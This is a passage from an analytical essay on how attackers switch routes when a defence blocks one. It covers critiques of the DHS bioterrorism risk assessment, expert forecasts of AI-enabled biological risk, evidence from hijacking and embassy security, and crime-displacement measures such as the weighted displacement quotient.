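DHS also criticised the proposed replacements for assuming that terrorists know which choices will kill the most people. The US government had spent a decade modelling such attacks and still could not always predict the results, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on how much harm terrorists expect to do, and nobody had it. This is a good objection to a model in which the attacker always finds the most harmful option. The committee itself called one of its models very conservative, because the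 defender in it prepares for the worst possible attack.

On the other points, DHS said that the White House and DHS leaders had asked for relative rankings, and that it could easily restore the absolute figures. It accepted that the formula for repeated attacks was wrong, but said the error had no effect on the results. The error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor, which cancelled out when DHS divided by the total. DHS added that a simpler analysis, done in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. That gives some reassurance about how the agents ranked under the defences of 2006, but it does not help predict how they would rank once the government had spent money on the agents at the top.

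DHS had also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to consult other experts and review the literature. They reported that specialists disagreed about the method, which DHS took as a reason not to discard the assessment. In 2010 the two published a fuller defence with three colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment. Brown and Cox, who wrote their 2011 paper in response, quote its formula:

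Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of a successful attack.

Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that "there is no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

They have a point, because probability theory lets an analyst ask how likely terrorists are to use route A if the defender has blocked it. The DHS tree already allowed each probability to depend on earlier branches, so analysts could have made the defence one of those branches. Suppose experts think the shares would change from 80%, 15% and 5% to 5%, 75% and 20% once A is blocked. The attempts on A fail, and the tree gives an average harm of 0.75 × 60 + 0.20 × 20 = 49, compared with 10 under the old shares. An event tree can therefore account for displacement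 if someone supplies the right probabilities.

Supplying them is hard because experts would need to give new answers for every combination of defences, and to answer well they would have to work out what the attacker would do in each case. Ten defences that the government can either buy or not buy make 1,024 combinations. The committee doubted that experts could work through such a complicated problem in their heads, and saw no evidence that they had. If experts do work it out, they may as well write down their reasoning so that others can check it.

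*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua applied to air marshals, as a compromise. The method produces probabilities for the attacker's actions, which the defender can put into an event tree and recalculate for each new defence without consulting the experts again.

DHS was also right that officials need some sort of ranking. They cannot develop countermeasures to 28 agents at once, and knowing that the risk depends on the attacker does not help them choose where to start. But to decide what to buy, they need a ranking of defences by how much harm each would prevent, which is different from a ranking of threats under present defences.

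### How the rankings change

Gregory Parnell, the committee's chairman, developed the alternative further in a January 2010 paper with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, two colleagues at the US Military Academy. They compared the standard method with a model in which the defender acts, the attacker responds and the defender acts again. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can produce a different ranking and may underestimate the risk.

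The running example shows how both can happen. An event tree ranks routes by their share of attacks multiplied by their harm. Route D would do 150 units of harm, but nobody has used it, so experts who rely on the record give it a probability of zero and it ranks last. In a model where the attacker can use any route and wants to do as much harm as possible, D ranks first. The total also rises, from an average of 90 units per attack to 150. Without D, the attacker would choose the most harmful of the other routes, and the total would still rise to 100, because an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it.

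If attackers seek the most harm and know how to do it, the standard method can only match or underestimate the true figure. If they want something else, or choose badly, a model of a perfectly informed attacker will overestimate it. Parnell and colleagues object to using probabilistic assessment for attackers' decisions, but would keep it for attackers' capabilities, the weaknesses of targets and the consequences of an attack. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) later compared the assumptions and results of event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods by applying them to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

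### An attacker who does research first

Gerald Brown, of Brown and Cox, had also served on the committee. Brown and Cox use examples of the five ranked attacks to show that a forecast can be self-defeating, if attackers avoid what the experts expect, or self-fulfilling, if attackers have no better guide than the experts' list. Both effects depend on attackers seeing the forecast, so a defender could prevent them by keeping it secret. Their main example is more troubling because secrecy would not help.

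An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, X and Y. Both sides know that X has a 30% chance of success and Y a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, a successful attack by either plan kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget between them, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die.

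Under the standard method, the analyst notes that Y is twice as likely as X to succeed, predicts that the attacker will choose Y, and advises the defender to guard against it. But suppose the attacker can find out for certain beforehand whether Y would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses Y. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker tries X, which succeeds 30% of the time.

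If the defender has guarded only against Y, the defence saves 900,000 lives when the attacker uses Y and none when the attacker uses X. The expected saving is

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.

If the defender has split the budget, the defence saves 800,000 lives whichever plan succeeds:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives. The difference looks larger in terms of the deaths that remain, which the same figures give.

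| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker cannot research Y | Expected deaths if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| All against X | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| All against Y | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who follows the standard advice expects 60,000 deaths, but 180,000 people die. Splitting the budget would have reduced the number of deaths by a fifth.

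The standard method gives the right answer when nothing the attacker could learn would change the attacker's choice. In Brown and Cox's version of this case, after doing research, the attacker will put Y's chance of success at either 80% or 40%, and X's at either 35% or 25%. Y is more likely to succeed whatever the research shows, so the attacker always chooses Y and the defender should guard against it.

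A defender may not know whether the attacker can do the research. On these figures, splitting the budget gives fewer expected deaths only if the chance that the attacker can do it is above 62.5%. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation instead of estimating that chance. The defender lists the probabilities that the attacker might plausibly act on and chooses the plan with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Splitting the budget is the better plan under this rule because its worst case is 144,000 deaths, compared with 180,000 for guarding only against Y.

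When the attacker can research both plans, there is a 28% chance that no attack takes place, so Brown and Cox are right that the defender is safest in this case if safety means fewer attacks. But the attacker's research never saves lives in this example, because the chance of a successful attack is 72% whether the attacker can research both plans or only Y, and 60% if the attacker can research neither.

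The example is also weaker evidence against event trees than it first appears, because an analyst who knew about the research could put a 60% chance of attack Y and a 40% chance of attack X into the tree and get the right answer. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but complain that the standard method does not do this. The example does not involve displacement either, because the attacker turns to X after discovering that Y would fail, and would do the same if the defender had spent nothing.

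### A record that points the wrong way

Another of their examples, which uses invented figures, does involve displacement. The defender has records of 2,111 past attacks of two types and can improve defences against one type.

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type X | Successful attacks of type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
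| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type Y as with type X. But the defender sees only the totals in the bottom row, where X seems four times as likely to succeed. That is only because elite attackers nearly always chose X. Guarding against X therefore seems the obvious choice, even if some attackers then switch to Y. If everyone switches and each group succeeds at its previous rate with Y, 49% of attacks succeed, up from 29% and well above the 11% that a defender relying on the bottom row would have expected.

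Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A change in who uses which route is enough to cause it, even if no one's skill changes. But the example does not explain why elite attackers who could succeed nine times in ten with Y chose X a thousand times. Perhaps a successful X attack was worth more to them, or good opportunities for Y were rare. If those opportunities were rare, most elite attackers could not move to Y, or would succeed less often when they did. The example shows that recorded success rates can badly mislead a defender, but not how often this happens.

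### Estimates of biological risk from AI

The same questions apply to recent estimates of how much AI might raise the risk of a biological attack. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if the models reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

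For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers asked about the risk in 2028 and how various safeguards would change it. Ezell and colleagues' argument calls for this comparison of risk with and without safeguards, since each answer is a probability that depends on a defence.

The survey estimates can account for switching, because the survey question covers any human-caused epidemic of that size. Forecasters can raise their estimates if they expect attackers to give up on a well-guarded AI model and use an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's monitoring. They can do the same if they expect attackers to change to a different pathogen or manage without AI. The question does not cover switching to an attack that kills fewer people or does not cause an epidemic.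 Readers also cannot tell from a single percentage whether the forecaster considered switching at all. Finding out would have required a separate question about what blocked attackers would do next.

Experts may also be unable to make such forecasts well. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' probabilities for the actions of nations and political leaders tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Tetlock co-wrote the survey, and its generalist forecasters partly address this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that people with strong forecasting records were better than specialists at predicting the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates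 of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. However, the study tested forecasts about skills, so it provides little evidence of how well anyone can predict an attacker's choice of route.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, takes a more traditional approach to estimating the risk that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It divides potential attackers into three groups by education and multiplies six quantities: the number of people in each group, the share with the technical ability, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

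Righetti then estimates what would happen if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further safeguards. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, largely because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The 90% range for the 1.0% figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

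| Estimate | Annual risk without the AI capabilities | Annual risk with them | Routes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | Any that causes an epidemic with 100,000 deaths |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | Viruses engineered by individuals or very small groups |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |

The rows are not independent, since Righetti also worked on the survey. They also measure different events, so subtracting one from another would not give the risk from all other routes. Even a reliable figure for those routes would not show how many more attackers would use them if the pathway in Righetti's model closed, because it would describe only how attackers choose among routes now.

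In Righetti's model, the share of people who would try the pathway doubles in the two less specialised groups when AI makes the work easier. If some of these additional people would otherwise have attacked in a different way, the total harm from all attacks rises by less than the harm from this pathway. The model's six quantities do not account for people who meet a safeguard and switch to another kind of attack. Righetti calls the pathway narrow and says that others, including misuse by states, need separate analysis.

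How much this omission matters depends on where blocked attackers would go. The model's figures can already include a switch from one engineered virus to another. Righetti's estimates also allow a rough calculation for switches to routes outside the model. The AI capabilities raise expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, so safeguards that cancelled their effect would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. If half of the attackers they stopped switched to routes that did a hundredth as much harm, about 60 of those deaths would still occur. If half switched to an equally deadly route, the number would be about 6,000. Righetti puts the toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million deaths, which few other attacks could approach, so the lower figure is the better guide for most alternatives except other ways of starting an epidemic.

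## Terrorism: attack records and case studies

Much of the evidence on what attackers do when a defence blocks their usual route comes from aircraft hijacking. From 5 January 1973 the US government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons, and hijackings of US aircraft fell sharply. The economist William Landes counted 124 from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts, and 11 from the start of 1973 to the third quarter of 1976 (*An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, 1978).

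### The fall in hijackings

Landes wanted to know how many hijackings the searches had prevented. Comparing the two totals would not answer that, because much else had changed. Air marshals had flown on some flights since late 1970. Courts had begun sentencing hijackers to an average of almost 30 years. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had been the hijackers' main destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. The share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba had already fallen from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, after news of how Cuba treated them reached the United States.

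Landes therefore fitted a statistical model to the years before the searches, using the chance of arrest and the likely punishment to explain how often people hijacked aircraft. He then used it to forecast hijackings for 1973 to 1976, assuming that there were no searches and that the chance of arrest stayed at its 1972 level. The forecasts exceeded the actual number of hijackings by 41 to 60, although the paper's conclusion puts the upper figure at 67. Landes attributed a little over half of the difference to the searches at the gate and the rest to a higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun. The treaty with Cuba may have contributed to that higher chance.

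A rival explanation was that hijacking had been a worldwide fad. Outside the United States, hijackings rose from 19 in 1961–67 to 174 in 1968–72, then fell to 56. Landes reasoned that if a fad explained the American figures, changes in US arrests and sentences would appear to predict foreign hijackings too, but they did not.

A cruder check gives a smaller effect. Hijackings per year fell by about 57% abroad and about 88% in the United States. If the American figure had also fallen by 57%, there would have been about 40 hijackings instead of 11, so by this estimate American measures prevented about 29. This estimate may be too low, since some foreign airports also installed metal detectors.

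The searches may have deterred even hijackers who seemed irrational. Of the 60 adult hijackers caught before 1973, 15 went to mental institutions, compared with 2 of the 12 caught afterwards. If the searches had deterred only mentally healthy hijackers, the share sent to institutions should have risen. Twelve cases are too few to be sure, but they don't suggest that mentally ill hijackers were impossible to deter.

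Landes put the extra cost of the searches at $194 million, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented. In those figures, a prevented hijacking is a complete gain. Landes counted only hijackings, so the study cannot show whether the people who stopped hijacking aircraft did something else instead.

### What happened to other attacks

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler also took up that question while analysing Landes's study. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that they expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. If one type of attack required more resources than before, groups would turn to similar types. This is more precise than predicting only that terrorists will do something else, because researchers know which types of attack to check for an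 increase.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) assesses six policies using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Transnational attacks involve attackers, victims or institutions from more than one country. The method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. It also includes a variable for each policy. For a lasting policy, this variable is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. In the model, a policy can therefore change the number of attacks of one type directly, and that change can then affect the numbers of other types in later quarters.

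Suppose that metal detectors cut hijackings by 6 a quarter and have no direct effect on kidnappings, but that each hijacking prevented in one quarter adds 0.2 kidnappings in the next. Suppose also that half of any rise in kidnappings carries over into the following quarter. Kidnappings then rise by 1.2 in the first quarter after hijackings fall, by 1.8 in the second, and eventually by 2.4. Anyone who looked only at the first quarter would miss half of the displacement. This invented example shows why Enders and Sandler distinguish short-run from long-run effects.

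Two types of attack are substitutes if one tends to rise when a policy pushes the other down, and complements if they tend to rise and fall together. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings increased. The metal detectors therefore seem to have caused both displacement and a diffusion of benefits.

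Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, plot hijackings and all other hostage-taking from 1968 to 1990. For three years after January 1973, hijackings fell steeply while other hostage-taking rose. They find this shift plausible because both kinds of attack can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy media coverage. An attacker who wants those things loses less by taking hostages in a building instead of an aircraft than by switching to bombing, which provides no hostages to bargain with.

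### How large the displacement was

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism. Only seven evaluated a counterterrorism policy with at least a moderately rigorous method, and five of those covered airport screening.

| Outcome after airport screening | Average change per period, usually a quarter | 95% confidence interval |
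|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Both together | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The table is reasonable evidence that other attacks rose, but it cannot show whether the total number of attacks went up or down. The second row averages estimates for different types of attack, so it does not mean that one new attack replaced each hijacking prevented. If screening raised each of four types by 7 a quarter, the average would be 7 but the total increase would be 28. Adding the estimates could also count some attacks twice, because a kidnapping in which someone died may count once as hostage-taking and again as an attack that caused a death.

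The estimates are also not independent. All but Landes's come from papers by Enders, Sandler or Jon Cauley, who wrote one of the papers with them. Those papers rely mainly on one family of attack chronologies. Lum and colleagues warn repeatedly that they pooled the results only for illustration.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, nevertheless calls airport screening "Promising" because it significantly reduced hijackings. The same page reports that other attacks increased and that the combined effect was not significant. A rating based on hijackings alone is useful to an airline, but a government responsible for everybody's safety needs the combined figure.

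### Embassies and the cost in lives

The United States strengthened its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. According to Enders and Sandler, this led to fewer hostage sieges and more assassinations in the long run. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe the same shift by location, with attacks on embassy grounds becoming rarer and attacks on US diplomats elsewhere becoming more common.

Lum and colleagues found no significant average effect from fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats. They estimated a fall of 0.45 attacks per period, with an interval from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 1.3. This finding is weak evidence against Enders and Sandler's result, because an average across types of attack will be close to zero if one type falls and another rises by a similar amount.

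Attack counts also don't measure how much harm each attack does. An assassination is an attempt to kill, whereas a siege can end with everyone alive. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed buildings and went after people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler similarly say of airports that the terrorists who gave up hijacking switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s.

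Hijackers who switched to kidnapping would then have done more harm (malign displacement), but metal detectors could still have reduced harm overall. If a kidnapping did one and a half times as much harm as a hijacking, the same ratio as route D to route A, metal detectors would have increased total harm only if more than two thirds of hijackers had switched. A shift that large is unlikely, since many hijackers wanted only to reach Cuba.

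Attacks may also have become deadlier because different people were carrying them out. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, note that left-wing groups generally tried to limit casualties, whereas religious fundamentalist groups wanted to cause as many as possible. In their data, religious groups made up 14% of the terrorist groups formed before 1990 and 30% of those formed later. According to the NSF, Sandler's work with Enders on the period after the Cold War also links the greater deadliness of attacks to religious groups and amateurs. As in Brown and Cox's example of elite and ordinary attackers, a change in who attacks can look like a change in how the same attackers behave.

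### Whether metal detectors caused the shift

Metal detectors were introduced at about the same time as the treaty with Cuba. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, could not separate the effects of three policies that began in January and February 1973, so they measured the combined effect. They modelled the time between successive hijacking attempts, using 826 attempts worldwide before 1986, and controlled for the year and the success of recent hijackings. Their coefficients imply the following changes.

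| Type of hijacking | Attempts | Change in the rate after early 1973 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| Flights from other countries | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |

The last row is hard to reconcile with displacement. If terrorists had switched from hijacking to kidnapping, they would have hijacked less, but Dugan and colleagues concluded that the 1973 measures had no effect on terrorist hijackings. If that is right, the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation.

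However, Dugan and colleagues' data do not establish that there was no effect. The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by nearly half, but with only 123 terrorist attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 76% to a rise of about 17%. They describe the evidence for a difference between terrorists and other hijackers as weak. Displacement could therefore have been substantial, but the data are also consistent with no displacement.

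Most hijackers weren't terrorists. In a later dataset of 1,019 hijackings from 1948 to 2007, the criminologist Susan Fahey and her co-authors classed only 122 as terrorism. So most of the people whom screening stopped were not those who might have turned to assassination. The data that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler plot blur this distinction, because they count an American flight diverted to Cuba as transnational terrorism if the hijacker wanted political asylum. Asylum seekers who gave up hijacking would lower the first line on their chart without raising the second.

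Enders and Sandler also had only one series to study, with 84 quarters of data and a single introduction of metal detectors, in the first quarter of 1973. Anything else that increased hostage-taking from about that time would look like an effect of the detectors. The attack on the Munich Olympics in September 1972 may have had that effect. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that Palestinian groups gained recruits after German police killed hostage-takers there, and more recruits could have meant more kidnappings even without the detectors.

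The prediction that terrorists would choose similar attacks offers a partial test. More recruits should lead to more attacks of every kind, whereas hijackers looking for a replacement should mostly take hostages elsewhere. Other hostage-taking did rise, as the economists expected. But Lum and colleagues list bombings and armed attacks among the types that increased after airport screening, and assassinations are a poor substitute for attackers who want to trade hostages for prisoners. The pattern fits a mixture of displacement and a general increase, but the published estimates do not measure how much of each there was.

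Some attackers may also have shifted to domestic terrorism, in which attackers and victims belong to the country where the attack happens. These data would miss that shift because they cover only transnational attacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report just over three domestic attacks for each transnational one from 1970 to 2000, and more than twelve from 2005 to 2020. They note that domestic terrorism rose markedly after rich countries tightened their borders in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tighter borders may have kept some attackers at home, but war is at least as likely a cause of the rise. Gaibulloev and Sandler count 52 religious terrorist groups that formed in 2001–06, and 23 of them emerged in Iraq after the invasion.

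The effect of a defence can also fade. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, partly because some hijackers had found ways round the metal detectors, which is a form of escalation, and partly because a new wave of people sought asylum in Cuba. An estimate that compares all the years after 1973 with all the years before therefore mixes the early period, when screening worked best, with the later one.

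### What groups did when a defence got in their way

Unlike a count of attacks, a case study can follow one group's decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, studied four sets of groups for DHS in *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007): Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah and its affiliates in South-East Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland. The study covered technologies that governments use to gather information, keep weapons and money from terrorists, protect targets, respond to attacks and investigate them.

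A research brief from RAND, *Getting Inside the Terrorist Mind* (2007), sorts the groups' responses into four kinds:

- They changed how they operated.
- They modified their own technology, or replaced it.
- They avoided the defence.
- They damaged or destroyed it.

Only some of these responses are displacement. A group that avoids a guarded building by attacking an unguarded one has switched targets, but one that escapes surveillance by changing its habits or disabling the system may go on attacking as before. In three of the four kinds of response, a group can keep its old route, so a count of attack types would show no substitution even though the defence had stopped working.

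RAND recommended that governments use a variety of defences that they can adjust and redeploy as terrorists find weak points, rather than rely on a "fortress" of formidable but fixed ones. Like reactive defence in Barth and colleagues' model, this approach works only if the defender can survive the attacks that reveal the weak points.

The four cases probably overstate how well terrorists adapt. All four groups fought long campaigns against governments, so they had time to learn and had already survived a great deal. Researchers would be less likely to choose a group that a new defence stopped in its first year, because there would be less to study. The cases show that capable organisations can respond in each of these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how many groups do.

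Brian Jackson, who led the RAND study, later worked on a way to estimate what a particular adversary would do. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger et al., 2018) uses a longer list of responses. An attacker can switch to another tactic or target, hide from the defence, avoid it without changing target or location, attack it, reorganise to compensate for it, or put up with its effects.

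If a group takes the last option and keeps using the defended route, the defender gets roughly the benefit that the record of past attacks would suggest, as with the users of route A who kept trying it and failed.

Jackson and colleagues used two sources to study al-Qaeda's preferences. They coded public records of how al-Qaeda and associated groups had responded to past defences, and called the results "expressed adaptation preferences". They also coded posts from jihadist internet forums and a few seized documents for what the writers preferred and what drove their decisions. These writings may give some warning of what the groups will do next.

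Each source has a bias. Someone who abandons a plan because of a defence usually leaves no attack to record, so public records contain more cases of attackers adapting than of attackers giving up. The forum posts were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to obtain, and people who discuss attacks online may never carry one out. Still, the method addresses the problem that the National Research Council found in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, because researchers can use it to study how an attacker responds to a defence.

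### Why many groups stay with what they know

Bombings made up more than half of all transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2021, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. They remained the most common method even as governments introduced metal detectors, fortified embassies and air marshals. This may reflect attachment to a familiar weapon, but a group that weighed its options rationally might also have chosen bombs throughout, because none of those defences made bombs much harder to use. "Bombing" is also a broad category, so a group can change its targets completely while still using bombs.

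Better evidence of attachment comes from attackers who keep using a route after it has become much harder. Airliners and airports appear to be "a continuing obsession" for some groups despite extraordinary security, according to a handbook chapter from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT, 2023). Attacks on trains and buses began in the early 1970s, according to the same chapter, and became more frequent and deadlier over the following decades. Some terrorists may therefore have moved from aircraft to trains while others kept attacking aircraft, in which case an average across all terrorists would describe neither group.

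Hijackers also copied one another. A 1986 study by Robert Holden, cited by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful hijacking for transport in the United States led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, typically about two months later. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to about two further attempts. Unsuccessful hijackings had no such effect, and each type led only to more of the same type. Copycat hijackers were fairly predictable from the record because they repeated what had recently worked.

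Imitation makes a defence more valuable. Suppose that 70% of transport hijackings succeed and each success inspires an average of 0.75 further attempts. Each original attempt then produces a total of 1 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.75), or about 2.1 attempts, counting itself, its imitators and their imitators. If a defence cuts the success rate to 10%, the total is about 1.1. The number of attempts falls by almost half even if the defence deters nobody directly, because there are fewer successes to copy. The would-be imitators never decide to hijack an aircraft, so they have no blocked plan to replace with another kind of attack.

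In November 1971 a hijacker using the name D. B. Cooper escaped with $200,000 in ransom, and 17 similar attempts followed. Landes reports that all 17 failed, and that by the end of 1972 the expected gain was too low to attract anyone else. Potential imitators did learn from these failures, but it took more than a year. The attempts also stopped before compulsory searches began, which is another reason not to credit metal detectors with the whole fall in hijackings.

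When groups do change quickly, they seem to choose attacks that take little preparation. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. Lum and colleagues found that the increase consisted mainly of threats, minor bombings and attacks without casualties. Hijackings and hostage-taking, which take more resources, changed less. This suggests which kinds of attack a group can add at short notice, although it is not a case of displacement, because the raid provoked attacks without blocking any route.

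A group can sometimes get skills it lacks from another group. RAND's 2007 brief also describes a study of 11 groups that shared knowledge and technology. These groups cared more about operational gains and losses than about shared ideology. Such cooperation makes switching easier, which means a lower *s* in the earlier model. It depends on trust between groups and on safe places to meet, and RAND recommends that governments disrupt both. A defender who blocks one route would keep more of the benefit by also making it harder to learn another.

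Distance also limits where groups shift their attacks. Gaibulloev and Sandler note that terrorist groups prefer to base themselves near the places they attack. A group with local supporters and local grievances gains little from learning that a country on another continent has weak airport security. Groups with international aims are freer to move, and Gaibulloev and Sandler expect stronger defences in rich countries to divert some of these groups' attacks to less secure countries.

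### Rare and very large attacks

Almost all of this evidence concerns attacks that happened often enough for a time series to measure changes in their frequency, such as a fall of six hijackings a quarter. A time series can measure almost nothing about an attack that might happen once in fifty years. Suppose a defence halves the annual chance of such an attack from 2% to 1%. The chance of seeing no attack in the next 20 years rises from 67% to 82%. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be poor evidence that the defence had worked, and no evidence about whether the attackers had switched to other routes.

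Counts also give a very large attack the same weight as a small one. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 add four to a count of hijackings, but Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that they killed as many people as all transnational terrorism from 1988 through 2000. Dugan and colleagues used the official US definition, under which a hijacking succeeds only if the hijackers reach their destination and escape immediate arrest or death, so all four would count as failures.

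Dugan and colleagues record no hijackings of flights from US airports between 1991 and 1999. Before the attack, an analyst who applied Laplace's rule of succession to those nine years would have put the chance of at least one hijacking in the next year at one in eleven. That is a defensible estimate of the frequency, but the analyst would have been wrong to assume that the next hijackers would want what earlier ones had wanted, such as a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and would do about as much harm.

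Case studies are more useful here because they can cover attackers' aims and abilities before an attack. RAND compared four explanations of what al-Qaeda hoped to achieve, using 14 major attacks, the group's statements and a survey of experts. The evidence best supported two explanations, that al-Qaeda wanted to frighten the United States into changing its policies and that it wanted to damage the American economy. A third, that local groups were pursuing their own aims, fitted most of the attacks after 2001 but was little help in predicting what an attack inside the United States would look like.

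Such findings help a defender work out which routes a known group would consider close substitutes. A group that wants to damage an economy will have different substitutes from one that wants its prisoners back, and may regard a less harmful route as no substitute at all. If nobody has identified the group, the defender has to decide which known group it is likely to resemble, and for the very largest attacks there are few known groups to choose from.

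## Crime prevention: trials and reviews that measure displacement

Ordinary crime is much easier to study than terrorism, because researchers can count thousands of incidents and police can try out a defence on some streets but not on others. Criminologists have used such comparisons to test the old objection that policing the worst streets will simply move crime nearby, and most of their evidence goes against it.

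### Measuring how much crime moved

Researchers usually compare crime in three areas: the treated area, where the defence operates; the surrounding area, where offenders would probably go if they moved; and a control area further away, which shows how crime would have changed without the defence.

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula:

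WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

*A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the treated, surrounding and control areas, before (0) and after (1) the defence begins. Dividing by the control area's figure removes any change that affected the whole city. If the defence worked, the denominator is negative, so a positive quotient means that crime also fell nearby, and a negative one means that it rose. Between 0 and −1, the rise nearby is smaller than the fall in the treated area. Below −1, the rise is larger, so the defence has increased crime overall.

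Suppose that burglaries fall from 100 to 70 in the treated area, rise from 50 to 55 in its surroundings and stay at 1,000 in the control area. Then

WDQ = (0.055 − 0.050) / (0.070 − 0.100) = 0.005 / −0.030 ≈ −0.17.

The treated area has 30 fewer burglaries and its surroundings have 5 more, so displacement offset a sixth of the reduction and the defence still prevented 25 burglaries overall.

This answer depends heavily on the control area. The table keeps the figures for the treated area and its surroundings the same and changes only the control area's later figure.

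| Burglaries in the control area afterwards | WDQ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | −0.50 | Half of the gain moved next door |
| 1,000 | −0.17 | A sixth of it moved |
| 1,100 | 0 | None of it moved |
| 1,200 | +0.10 | The surroundings benefited too |

If burglary fell by a tenth in the control area, evaluators would expect 90 burglaries in the treated area even without the defence, and 45 in the surroundings, where there were actually 55. The apparent displacement therefore doubles from 5 burglaries to 10, and the apparent gain shrinks by 10. If the defence also deters burglars in the control area, evaluators will underestimate its effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests choosing a control area outside the ring where such effects are likely.

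Chance can also easily change a count of about 50 burglaries by ten from one year to the next, so a rise of five does not by itself show displacement. Cahill therefore treats the quotient as a description that can suggest displacement but cannot measure its exact size. The quotient consistently pointed to a diffusion of benefits around two redeveloped housing sites in Washington, D.C., but the results in Milwaukee were mixed.

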